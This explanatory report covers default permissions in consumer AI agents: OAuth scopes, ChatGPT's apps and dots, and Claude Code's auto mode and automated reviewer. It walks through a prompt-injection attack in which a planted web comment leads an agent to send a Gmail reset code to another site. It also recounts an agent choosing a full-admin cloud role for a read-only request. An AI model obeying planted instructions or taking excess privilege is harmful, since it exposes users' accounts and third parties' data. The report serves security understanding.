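# Default permissions in consumer AI agents and who bears the risk

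## What are an AI agent's default permissions?

An AI agent is a product in which a language model takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending email, editing files, running commands or paying for things. Its default permissions are what it may access or do if the user changes no settings. The vendor, the company that supplies the agent, chooses these defaults. Because an agent works with real accounts and files, a wrong action can cost money, destroy records or expose private information. The breadth of its access limits how much damage it can do. Contract, consumer law and product liability determine who bears the loss.

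### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so a wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent uses the same kind of model, but a surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the actions the model selects. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is an ordinary program with defined inputs, such as one that looks up a calendar or sends a message.

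The loop starts when the runtime gathers the user's request, descriptions of the tools and any saved notes about the user, and passes them to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a cap on the number of steps. Nobody writes the sequence of actions in advance. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same written instructions can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the other text the model receives, so a user cannot work out from the setup alone what the agent will do.

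The UK's Competition and Markets Authority distinguishes agents from other AI tools in a similar way. According to the law firm Cripps's summary of its position, existing tools typically respond to prompts, while agentic systems plan steps and take actions, such as making purchases or managing subscriptions, with little or no human intervention.

### Reach, approval and enforcement

The word "permission" covers three settings that a vendor can choose separately. Reach is the set of accounts, folders and networks the agent can access. Approval determines which actions the agent may take without asking the user first. Enforcement is whatever keeps the agent within those limits.

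Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, similarly distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities open to it, from its permissions, its authority to use them. The distinction is useful because one can be broad while the other is narrow. An agent may have access to a whole mailbox but show an approval prompt, a message asking the user to allow or refuse one action, before every email it sends. Another may have access to only one folder but be able to change anything in it without asking. A vendor that advertises "asks before sending" has told users when the agent needs approval, but not how much it can access.

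Four main mechanisms limit what an agent can do, and they differ considerably in strength. The account provider can refuse any request that exceeds the access the user granted. A mail service, for example, will not delete a message for an app with read-only access, whatever the model outputs. The operating system can restrict access to files and networks in the same way, for instance by confining the agent to a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can touch. Some vendors add a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. It may catch things that a fixed rule would miss, but it can also err. Sometimes the only limit is the agent's own written instructions, such as "never send email without checking with the user." Pirch and colleagues class this kind of text as suggestion rather than enforcement, because later text in the conversation can override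 it.

Where real checks exist, it also matters where they run. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on machines they control, and three other open-source agents with similar designs. In all four, the code that checked file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Operating systems separate such functions so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

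### How an OAuth grant works

Agents commonly access online accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which the app stored the user's password. The app then had far more access than it needed, and the user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other app too. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that represents a limited grant of access. Scopes, which are named units of access such as reading mail or sending mail, set the limits.

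Suppose a user wants to link an agent to a mail account. Such a link is a connector, though OpenAI calls its connectors apps. For an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, the grant goes like this:

1. The user presses "connect." The vendor's server sends the user's browser to the mail provider, along with a list of the scopes that the vendor wants.
2. The user logs in on the provider's own page, so the vendor never sees the password.
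3. The provider shows a consent screen describing the scopes, and the user approves.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the vendor with a temporary code.
5. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token. The provider may add a refresh token.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes. The provider checks the token and refuses anything outside its scopes.
7. The access token soon expires. The vendor's server then presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, with no action by the user.

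The vendor stores the tokens on its own server, where, as Hardt and colleagues note, the user cannot access them. If they are bearer tokens, anyone with a copy can use them as freely as the vendor can, which is one reason access tokens are short-lived. The refresh token lets the vendor keep its access after an access token expires. The provider decides how long the refresh token lasts and may, for example, keep extending it as long as the app uses it at least once every seven days. A user who connects an account for one task may therefore leave the agent with access for months, unless the user revokes it.

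OAuth itself defines no scopes. The provider defines the available scopes, the vendor chooses which ones to request, and the user approves or refuses. If the vendor doesn't specify any scopes, the provider must either apply its own default or reject the request.

### Why the scopes come before the task

The user presses "connect" before typing any requests, which may follow over many weeks and serve quite different purposes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* that OAuth assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of scopes at the outset, whereas an agent's needs may emerge only as it plans and works. Tabata (2026) adds in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions, while an agent's task can run for a long time across several systems.

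A vendor that does not know whether a user will want an agent to search, answer or delete mail has a reason to request permission for all three. In *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez describe this pattern from the perspective of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Their example is a connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Its developers may request broad access because a future task might need any part of it, though Vargas and colleagues think most users would rather grant less.

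The protocol does let an agent start with limited access. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent connecting for the first time should request the scopes that the service names in its reply. If the service names none, the agent should request every scope on the service's published list. That list should contain only the minimum needed for basic functions, but the rule doesn't protect users if a service's developers put every scope on it. If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the service can refuse and name the missing scope, and the agent can ask the user for more access. The new request should include the old scopes as well as the new one, so access tends to build up over the life of a connection.

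Google likewise advises developers to request scopes only when they need them. An app that can save events to a calendar, for example, should not ask for calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar." An agent's task may have no such moment. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday the assistant has found a spot, and a consent screen asks Alice to let it book parks and write to the calendar. The screen has no space to explain why, and Alice cannot ask which park it chose or what it costs. If she refuses, the task fails, but agreeing, they write, "feels like signing a blank check." A vendor that asks early therefore has to guess which permissions the agent will need, while one that asks late may interrupt the user with an unexplained request that is hard to judge.

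Some providers let users decline individual permissions (scopes) that an app requests. GitHub and Google were among those already doing so when Cloudflare added the option, according to InfoQ (2026). On Cloudflare, the app's developer decides which scopes users can decline, and the app still receives every scope it requested unless the user deselects some.

OAuth covers only online accounts. On the user's own computer, the operating system limits access to files and programs. Chen and colleagues find no standard way to turn a request such as "clean up my downloads folder" into access to that folder alone. They write that developers often work around this by installing the agent with broad, lasting permissions, sometimes all the permissions the user has.

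### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where one of their eight design principles is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces their list to five principles Saltzer had published a year earlier, drawn from work on Multics, an early system that many people used at once.

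Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also gives investigators fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know."

The same list includes a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults and credit to E. Glaser in 1965. A program starts with no access, and the designer must give a reason for each thing it may reach. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer grants access item by item and forgets one, somebody soon finds that the program can't do something it should. If the designer grants everything and then lists exceptions, a forgotten exception leaves access open, and normal use may never reveal it.

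Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to most software. Unlike a payroll program, a general-purpose agent gets a new job with every request, so the least access "necessary to complete the job" keeps changing while the token on the vendor's server stays the same. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated some of this difficulty in 1975, when they warned that letting running programs request changes to access "introduces much complexity" into a protection system. Stix and colleagues still apply the principle to AI systems, and it is the first principle in the companion report on agents to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published by Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI).

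Prompt injection is another reason to limit an agent's access, besides accident and error. Someone plants text in a web page, email or file, and the agent treats it as instructions. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and outside material as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues found this arrangement in all four agents they studied.

### An example: finding a meeting time

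An agent needs very little access to carry out a request like "Find half an hour for me and Priya next week." One scope in Google's *CalendarScopes* shows when people are free or busy, without event titles or details. A wider scope lets an app see and download every calendar the user can open, but not change anything.

Two hypothetical agents could take the request. One has only the wider calendar scope. The other also has the broadest Gmail scope, which Google describes as the power to "read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email." Neither shows approval prompts. Both will usually do the job equally well, but if something goes wrong, the second can also affect the user's email.

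| Mistake | Agent that can only read the calendar | Agent that can also read, send and delete mail |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads a date | It suggests a bad time to the user | It emails the bad time to Priya |
| It confuses two people called Priya | It suggests a time that suits the wrong person | It sends a private email thread to a stranger |
| It takes old invitations for clutter | Google refuses the deletion | It deletes messages beyond recovery |

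At worst, the calendar agent could cause a missed or double-booked meeting. A person has to act on its suggestion before anything happens, and can often catch the error. The mail agent could send a confidential message to the wrong person or permanently delete correspondence, and the user may not find out until afterward. The user could write "do not delete anything" in the request, but that would only instruct the model, and the token would still allow deletion.

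The mail agent does have an advantage because it can send the invitation once it has found a time, while the calendar agent leaves that to the user. But sending an invitation does not require the broadest scope. Google offers one scope that allows only sending, and another that allows reading and sending but not permanent deletion. It advises developers to request the broadest scope only if their app must delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash.

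### Who may carry a loss

When a mistake of this kind does harm, the user, the vendor or an outsider can bear the loss. The user may lose mail, money or the time it takes to fix the problem. The vendor may bear part of the cost if it refunds or compensates the user, or if a court or regulator holds it responsible.

Outsiders are people with no part in the arrangement. In the example, they include the Priya who receives a private thread by mistake and anyone whose health, pay or family troubles the thread describes. Chen and colleagues call a person described in this way a "data subject," meaning someone whom the accessed data concerns but who neither owns the account nor takes part in the authorization. A data subject never saw the consent screen or accepted the vendor's terms.

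## What can personal assistants do with email and accounts by default?

ChatGPT cannot read a user's Gmail until the user connects the account. After that, by default, it can act without asking when OpenAI considers the action low-risk, while riskier actions may trigger an approval prompt. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so its defaults matter to many people, even if only some have connected a mailbox.

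What personal assistants can do with email and accounts changes quickly, so a description that is a few months old can easily be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI introduced new approval settings for workplaces in June, let users link several Google accounts at once in August, launched always-on agents called dots in September, and let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords in December.

### Connecting a mailbox to ChatGPT

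OpenAI calls connectors apps. An app may come inside a plugin, which is a package the user installs. The user opens the Plugins page, chooses a plugin and connects an account. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* describes the Gmail plugin as a way to find emails, "pull out useful details, and draft replies." The Google Calendar plugin can check availability and create events.

Lazyweb, a library of app designs, shows the screens that lead to a Gmail connection. The first is an announcement inside the chat app that the assistant can refer to the user's emails and calendar events. The user can dismiss it or try a ready-made request, such as help replying to emails. The Gmail consent screen comes later, so the user sees an offer of help before any description of the access it requires.

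ChatGPT's Gmail app originally drafted replies without sending them. Timms (2026), a co-founder of the email software company Drag, reports in *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT* that since June 2026 the app has also been able to send replies from ChatGPT on the web, one at a time and with the user's approval. Timms adds that the app does not delete or file mail.

For an action to work, OpenAI must support it in the app and the matching Google scope must be approved. According to OpenAI, if an action is enabled in ChatGPT but its Google scope has not yet been approved, the user may see a message about authorization or administrator approval.

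The Outlook apps work similarly but use Microsoft's consent system instead of Google's. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* also covers shared mailboxes, which several people use, and delegated mailboxes, which one person manages for another. One employee's connection may therefore let ChatGPT read mail that belongs partly to colleagues.

Apple's iCloud is an exception to the OAuth arrangement. OpenAI's plugins for iCloud Mail and Calendar, released in October 2026, require an app-specific password (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*). The user creates this extra password for one app and can cancel it without changing the main one. Unlike an OAuth token, it does not come with a list of scopes for the user to approve.

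### What ChatGPT may do without asking

Once an account is connected, a second group of settings determines when ChatGPT must ask. As of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed four levels:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- Allow read actions: it reads without asking, but asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it carries out low-risk actions without asking. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
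- Allow all actions: it does anything the app supports without further approval prompts.

The third level is the default, though a setting for the account, workplace, app or connection can override it. The second level already covers reading, so "low-risk actions" presumably include some changes, but OpenAI does not list them. Its examples of actions that can require additional review include sending an email or invitation, creating a record, editing or deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. Adding a calendar event might count as creating a record, so a user cannot easily tell whether ChatGPT would ask first.

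OpenAI says the broadest permission level "carries elevated risk." It leaves that level out of the standard account-wide menu but may offer it for an individual app or connected account.

Users can also change permissions from an approval prompt, without opening the settings menu. Besides refusing an action or allowing it once, a user may be able to approve it and allow all future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" button, which stops repeated prompts for the actions it covers. A user tired of interruptions can therefore loosen permissions in the middle of a task. OpenAI does not offer that button to members of managed workplaces, or for actions that need additional safety review.

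Workplace accounts have a similar default under another name. According to the 8 June 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes, administrators can choose from settings that include "Always ask," "Any changes" and "Important actions." The default, "Important actions," lets ChatGPT read from apps automatically but makes it ask before actions that could have significant effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse. For both personal and workplace accounts, OpenAI offers a setting that requires approval for every change but starts users on a looser one.

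ChatGPT can also work on mail while the user is away. Eligible users can create a task that starts when a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account, with conditions on the sender or subject. The task has the same access to Google as the connection. It stays active until the user pauses or deletes it, or disconnects Gmail.

Sesame, which also offers personal agents, divides permissions somewhat differently. Its June 2026 help text for Google apps lists "Draft and send emails (with your approval)" among its agents' Gmail abilities (Sesame, 2026). The calendar entry, "Create, update, and delete events," doesn't mention approval. Sesame's agents may still ask before deleting an event, but a user wouldn't expect that from the entry. Deleting a meeting can do as much harm as sending a badly worded email, especially if other people were due to attend.

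### Setting up a dot

A dot uses connected apps too, but it keeps working between conversations and looks for things to do. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business customers. It opened them to the Plus plan on 2 December, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Users can also give a dot access to their own laptops.

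A personal assistant can require little setup. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes tapping the Dots tab on a phone and receiving observations from the dot without entering anything else. This is possible partly because a new dot already has information about its user. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, as of 4 December 2026, it starts with context from ChatGPT memory, the facts ChatGPT has saved from earlier conversations. The user can then connect apps and give the dot a goal.

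The shared memory is difficult to inspect. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security news article that draws on OpenAI's help pages, quotes OpenAI as saying that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories." Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops further sharing but does not remove what the dot has already received.

OpenAI says users can "choose what [the assistant] can do on its own." Until they do, several default limits apply, depending on the type of action.

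When a dot does research that nobody requested, it has only read-only tools. TechSpot reports that these tools cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any follow-up action the research suggests goes through separate checks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions "a separate check before dots act," as well as Custom Rules, which let users set preferences about what a dot does.

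OpenAI's example shows how the stages fit together. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve." The user did not ask for the search and may not know about it until the dot reports the result, but the dot needs the user's consent before it sends the first message to anyone else.

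Website access has its own setting, under "Cloud browser." It offers three choices, including "Always ask," which makes the dot ask before opening each new site, and "Always allow," which OpenAI says "is not recommended." Xcelcor tells readers to "keep" "Always ask," which suggests it is the default.

Dots also ask before they make a payment or booking. For the actions OpenAI considers most sensitive, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over the browser and do it personally. This is a stronger safeguard than an approval prompt, because someone who approves prompts out of habit can't approve a bank transfer that way. It depends on the dot, or one of OpenAI's checks, recognizing that an action is sensitive.

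OpenAI's help pages are more cautious about the risk than its launch material. *Introducing dots* calls dots "always-on agents built to handle everything" and has a section headed "You're always in control." In the help pages, OpenAI warns of prompt injection through web pages, emails and documents. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's statement that its defenses reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it." OpenAI also tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

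On personal plans, another setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI trains its models on a dot's actions and on data from connected apps. Xcelcor advises users who object to turn it off, which implies that it is usually on. However, Timms reports that OpenAI excludes data from connected Google apps from training, with narrow exceptions.

OpenAI says dots have been available by default to members of eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces since 18 November 2026, though administrators can opt out. Before then, administrators could try dots in a preview. Each member still has to create a dot and connect accounts to it before it can access them.

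### How dots sign in and pay

Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to what OpenAI calls "supported websites," though OpenAI has not published a list of them. It can use logins saved in ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected 1Password account, or the password manager on the user's phone.

With 1Password, the dot first asks to sign in. The user picks the saved login, checks the website address and approves. The password then goes to the dot's browser, and OpenAI says the model never sees it. Users who do not save their passwords can type one into a sign-in form that ChatGPT displays, and that password also bypasses the model. These protections do not cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

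The user's approval of a login lasts longer than the task. As Xcelcor points out, the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session, so the user approves the login once rather than on every visit. Some websites sign people out after a few minutes without activity, while others keep them signed in for months.

Payments have a stricter default. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Face ID check for each purchase and payment tokens that replace the card number. Wallet was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States, and Ortiz reports that Plus subscribers there got it on 2 December.

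Face ID makes it harder to approve a purchase by accident than an ordinary "Allow" button does, and the user cannot approve a series of purchases in advance. OpenAI says Wallet also preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. A user who is charged for the wrong thing may therefore be able to dispute the charge with the card company, but no similar protection covers an email sent to the wrong person.

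The table compares the two OpenAI products.

| Question | ChatGPT with connected apps, June–October 2026 | Dots, September–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it have at the start? | No Gmail or Outlook account until the user connects one | Context from ChatGPT memory, a cloud computer and a browser; outside accounts only once connected |
| Can it read, send or delete? | With Gmail, it can search, read, draft and send an approved reply, but not delete | Unrequested research is read-only; other work depends on the connected apps and on what each website lets a signed-in user do |
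| What needs approval? | Riskier actions may; low-risk ones do not | Signing in with a saved login, payments and bookings; also each new website under "Always ask" |
| Does it run while the user is away? | Yes, in tasks that the user has set up | Yes, as its normal way of working |
| How does it handle passwords? | It uses OAuth for Google; iCloud needs an app-specific password | The user approves a saved login or types a password into a form; the model does not see it |
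| How does it pay? | Purchases are among the actions that may need additional review | Through Wallet in the US, with a security check for every purchase |
| How does the user end access? | Disconnect the account in ChatGPT's settings | Disconnect apps and 1Password, clear the browser's cookies, and pause or delete the dot |

### Connectors and signed-in browsers

An agent can often reach the same account through either a connector or a browser, and the two offer very different protection. With a connector, the provider enforces the scopes the user granted.

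An agent with a browser uses the site's ordinary pages. When someone logs in, the site stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with each request, and the site responds as it would to the account's owner. The site shows no consent screen or list of scopes. Whoever controls the browser can delete a message, change a delivery address or cancel a subscription if the owner can do so on that site.

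Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a hotel has confirmed a booking. If the agent has a read-only connector and mistakenly tries to delete the confirmation, the mail provider blocks the request. If the agent has instead logged in to the user's webmail, the delete button works, and the only safeguards are the agent's judgment, any checks the vendor has added and any extra step the website requires, such as entering the password again.

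If the password is hidden from the model, the model can't reveal it to an attacker or use it elsewhere. But once a dot has signed in, it can act on the account without the password.

Vendors therefore have to create limits that a provider would otherwise enforce. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's earlier browser-using product, shows some of the options. At its launch in July 2025, it prompted users to log in to sites themselves, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which OpenAI now marks as outdated. The agent's help page mentions confirmations for high-impact actions, monitoring for prompt injection and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI adds that these measures "don't eliminate all risks."

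The same help page gives an example of an attack that uses both kinds of access. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. While browsing, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The agent gets the code through the Gmail connection, and uses the browser both to read the instructions and to send the code out. A read-only Gmail scope would not prevent this, because the agent only needs to read the code in Gmail.

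In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in, ChatGPT can read a page only when a setting called Page Visibility is on for that site, according to an undated summary of OpenAI's documentation by Magic Mirror Security. Atlas also filters out passwords and card numbers before it summarizes pages for its memory. Page Visibility resembles a scope in that the user can exclude a bank's website altogether. Unlike Google's scopes, though, it is enforced by OpenAI's own software, without the bank's involvement.

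Websites do not always accept agents that arrive this way. Amazon has blocked shopping attempts by Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the grounds that Muse failed to identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI says that websites need to avoid blocking agents inadvertently, and that payment and risk systems need to recognize legitimate purchases by agents.

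The dispute matters for risk as well as competition. A shop that cannot tell an agent from its owner has no reason to treat an odd order as a possible software error. If the agent identifies itself, the shop could ask for another confirmation, limit what the agent may buy, or refuse the order, much as a provider can limit an app through scopes.

### How access grows after connection

ChatGPT, dots and Sesame all require the user to take a step before the agent can read a mailbox. At least at the level of whole accounts, this is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Within a connected account, the defaults are more permissive, and access is rarely limited to the task that prompted the user to connect it.

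Reading email is the clearest example of a default permission. When OpenAI brought Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts into ordinary chats in 2025, it told users that "Once you enable them, ChatGPT will automatically reference them when relevant," as quoted in BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts*. Users no longer had to select the account each time. Someone who connects Gmail to find one receipt may later ask for gift ideas and get an answer based on private correspondence. Many people would find that useful, and it was the purpose of the feature, but it also means that the user's original reason for connecting the account no longer limits which emails the model reads.

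Since 28 August 2026, ChatGPT has accepted several Google accounts in the same conversation, Notebookcheck reports, and one of OpenAI's examples is finding an email across several inboxes. A user with personal and work accounts may want this, but it gives the same agent access to both sets of mail, so a mistake or malicious instruction in one account could expose information from the other.

Approval settings can also carry over to new connections. OpenAI lets users set an account-wide default before they connect any individual account. Each connected account inherits that default unless the user sets it separately, so a default that seemed reasonable for a calendar may later apply to a mailbox.

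Ending access takes more steps than granting it. Changing an app's permission level does not disconnect the app or revoke the access that the provider has already granted. To do that, the user must disconnect the account in ChatGPT, and the provider may offer a separate way to unlink it. If a dot has signed in to a site through its browser, the user must clear that site's cookies under the "Cloud browser" settings to sign it out. Disconnecting 1Password removes the source of saved logins but does not sign the dot out.

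The new Activity view shows what a dot is doing and has done, which makes it easier to notice access that is still in use. Ortiz says users can also stop or redirect tasks there. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can forward only the thread that needs attention. This could spare some users from connecting their whole mailbox.

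## What can coding and desktop agents do with files and the shell by default?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run on a programmer's computer. By default, both edit the files in a project and run many commands without asking. Codex starts in a sandbox that blocks network access and changes to files outside the project folder, and it asks the user before going beyond those limits. Claude Code starts without a sandbox, and a second model allows or blocks commands. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and command.

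### What a shell command can reach

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. When an agent runs a shell command on someone's computer, the operating system treats the command as that person's own. Unlike a mail connector, the command has no scopes to limit it. It can open, change or delete any file the person can, including the server keys, cloud credentials and browser profiles that other programs keep on the disk, and it can send those files over the internet. Some system changes need an administrator's password, but deleting a folder of family photographs does not.

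Rules that match the text of a command give only partial protection, because one command can start others. `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project, runs whatever script the project lists under that name. A command beginning with `python` can run any Python program. Anthropic also warns that a rule requiring approval for `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, does not match the command when an option comes between the two words.

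A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. The operating system starts the command with reduced permissions, and OpenAI explains that the same limits apply to every program the command starts. If the sandbox allows writing only in the project folder, a test script cannot delete a file elsewhere.

### How Claude Code's default changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the product's original default "purposefully conservative." Claude Code could read files freely, but the user had to approve every file write and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and leave it unattended. Some developers avoided the prompts by using the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which turns on bypass mode. In this mode, the agent acts with no automated reviewer and almost no approval prompts.

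Anthropic's compromise was auto mode, which hands approvals to a second model, the automated reviewer. Anthropic released it as a research preview for its Team plan in the week of 23 March, according to the company's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments because the reviewer might still allow some risky actions.

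On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic argued that users were approving nearly every permission prompt, and that its automated reviewer had stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers had.

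The exception for business customers lasted about two months or a little longer. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual, the mode that asks for permission, as the default for Enterprise plans and API keys. By 24 November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan and provider in recent versions of Claude Code, for use in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

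Sessions that still start in Manual include those at organizations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and those running a model that auto mode doesn't support. Automated runs, started by a script with nobody at the keyboard, also begin in Manual. In those runs, Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organization.

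On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in "most Claude apps" on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change therefore affects many users who aren't programmers. Claude Desktop and the side panel of Claude's Chrome extension both have a menu of three permission modes, including Auto and Manual, which Anthropic used to label "Ask before acting."

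Anthropic also changed its advice about isolation. In September, its table of common setups listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None," with a note that a sandbox or container provides extra protection. The company still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies decides what happens:

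1. Claude Code looks for a permission rule. Users and administrators can write rules that block an action, require an approval prompt or allow it. If a rule allows `npm test`, the command normally runs with no further check.
2. It lets read-only actions and file edits in the working directory, the folder where the session started, go ahead. Edits to protected files, such as those that configure the shell or Claude Code itself, need review.
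3. It sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer, which by default is the model Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these actions are shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. If the reviewer blocks it, Claude receives a reason and can look for another way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users cannot change either number.

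Except in background sessions, Claude Code asks the user for permission the first time Claude uses one of its file-reading tools outside the working directory. One possible answer allows all such reads from then on, so a single click can give Claude access to every file the user can read.

The automated reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic removes the results so that text planted in a web page or file cannot influence the reviewer directly. A separate check scans the results for signs of prompt injection. Without the results, the reviewer may lack facts it needs. To supply one such fact, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and tells the reviewer what it found. If the reviewer gives no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action,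 in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Auto mode also suspends some permissions that users granted earlier. Many had written broad rules to stop the prompts, such as allowing every shell command or every command beginning with `python`, which would let almost anything skip the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users also allowed all commands starting with `python`.

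When the user leaves auto mode, Claude Code restores the rules it had suspended. Someone who switches to Manual mode to be more careful may therefore have less protection against certain commands. For example, if an old rule allows `python`, Manual mode runs `python` commands without an approval prompt or a review.

Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, remain active in auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that even a narrow rule can let a destructive option through without review. An optional setting sends every shell command for review, which adds some delay.

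### What the automated reviewer blocks and allows

The reviewer follows a long list of written rules. By default, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live production systems, permanent destruction of files that existed before the session, and "force pushes," which can overwrite the history of a shared code repository. The user can lift most of these blocks with a specific enough request. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, but asking it to force-push a named branch does.

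Sending private code or secrets to an outside destination falls in a stricter category of actions, which auto mode blocks even when the user asks for them. Anthropic says the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A few actions never get automatic approval, even if the reviewer would allow them. Claude Code always asks the user or refuses when a tool has been marked "ask" by the user or organization, or when it recognizes a command to delete the user's home folder or a top-level system folder. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before Claude Code refuses the deletion. Anthropic cautions that the deletion check covers only two commands and can miss some forms of them, so it does not replace a sandbox.

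Auto mode also lets Claude install the software packages that a project lists, make read-only web requests, and send stored credentials to the service they belong to. Claude may also push code to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one. Unless the repository has its own protection, a mistake in that code can reach colleagues before anyone has looked at it. Developers who want to approve each push have to add a rule.

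Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push," the reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction is lost if the message containing it is removed. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for users who need a guarantee.

In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The reviewer compared the request with the action and blocked it. Checking the employee's account permissions would not have helped, because the account evidently had the power to grant that role. This kind of review applies least privilege to a single task, which OAuth scopes fixed in advance handle poorly, but it depends on a model judging correctly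 every time.

### Codex's sandbox and Auto-review

Claude Code has a sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. When a user turns it on, the operating system limits where shell commands can write and which websites they can contact. The sandbox does not cover the agent's own file tools or local connector programs, and it works on Windows only if the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it.

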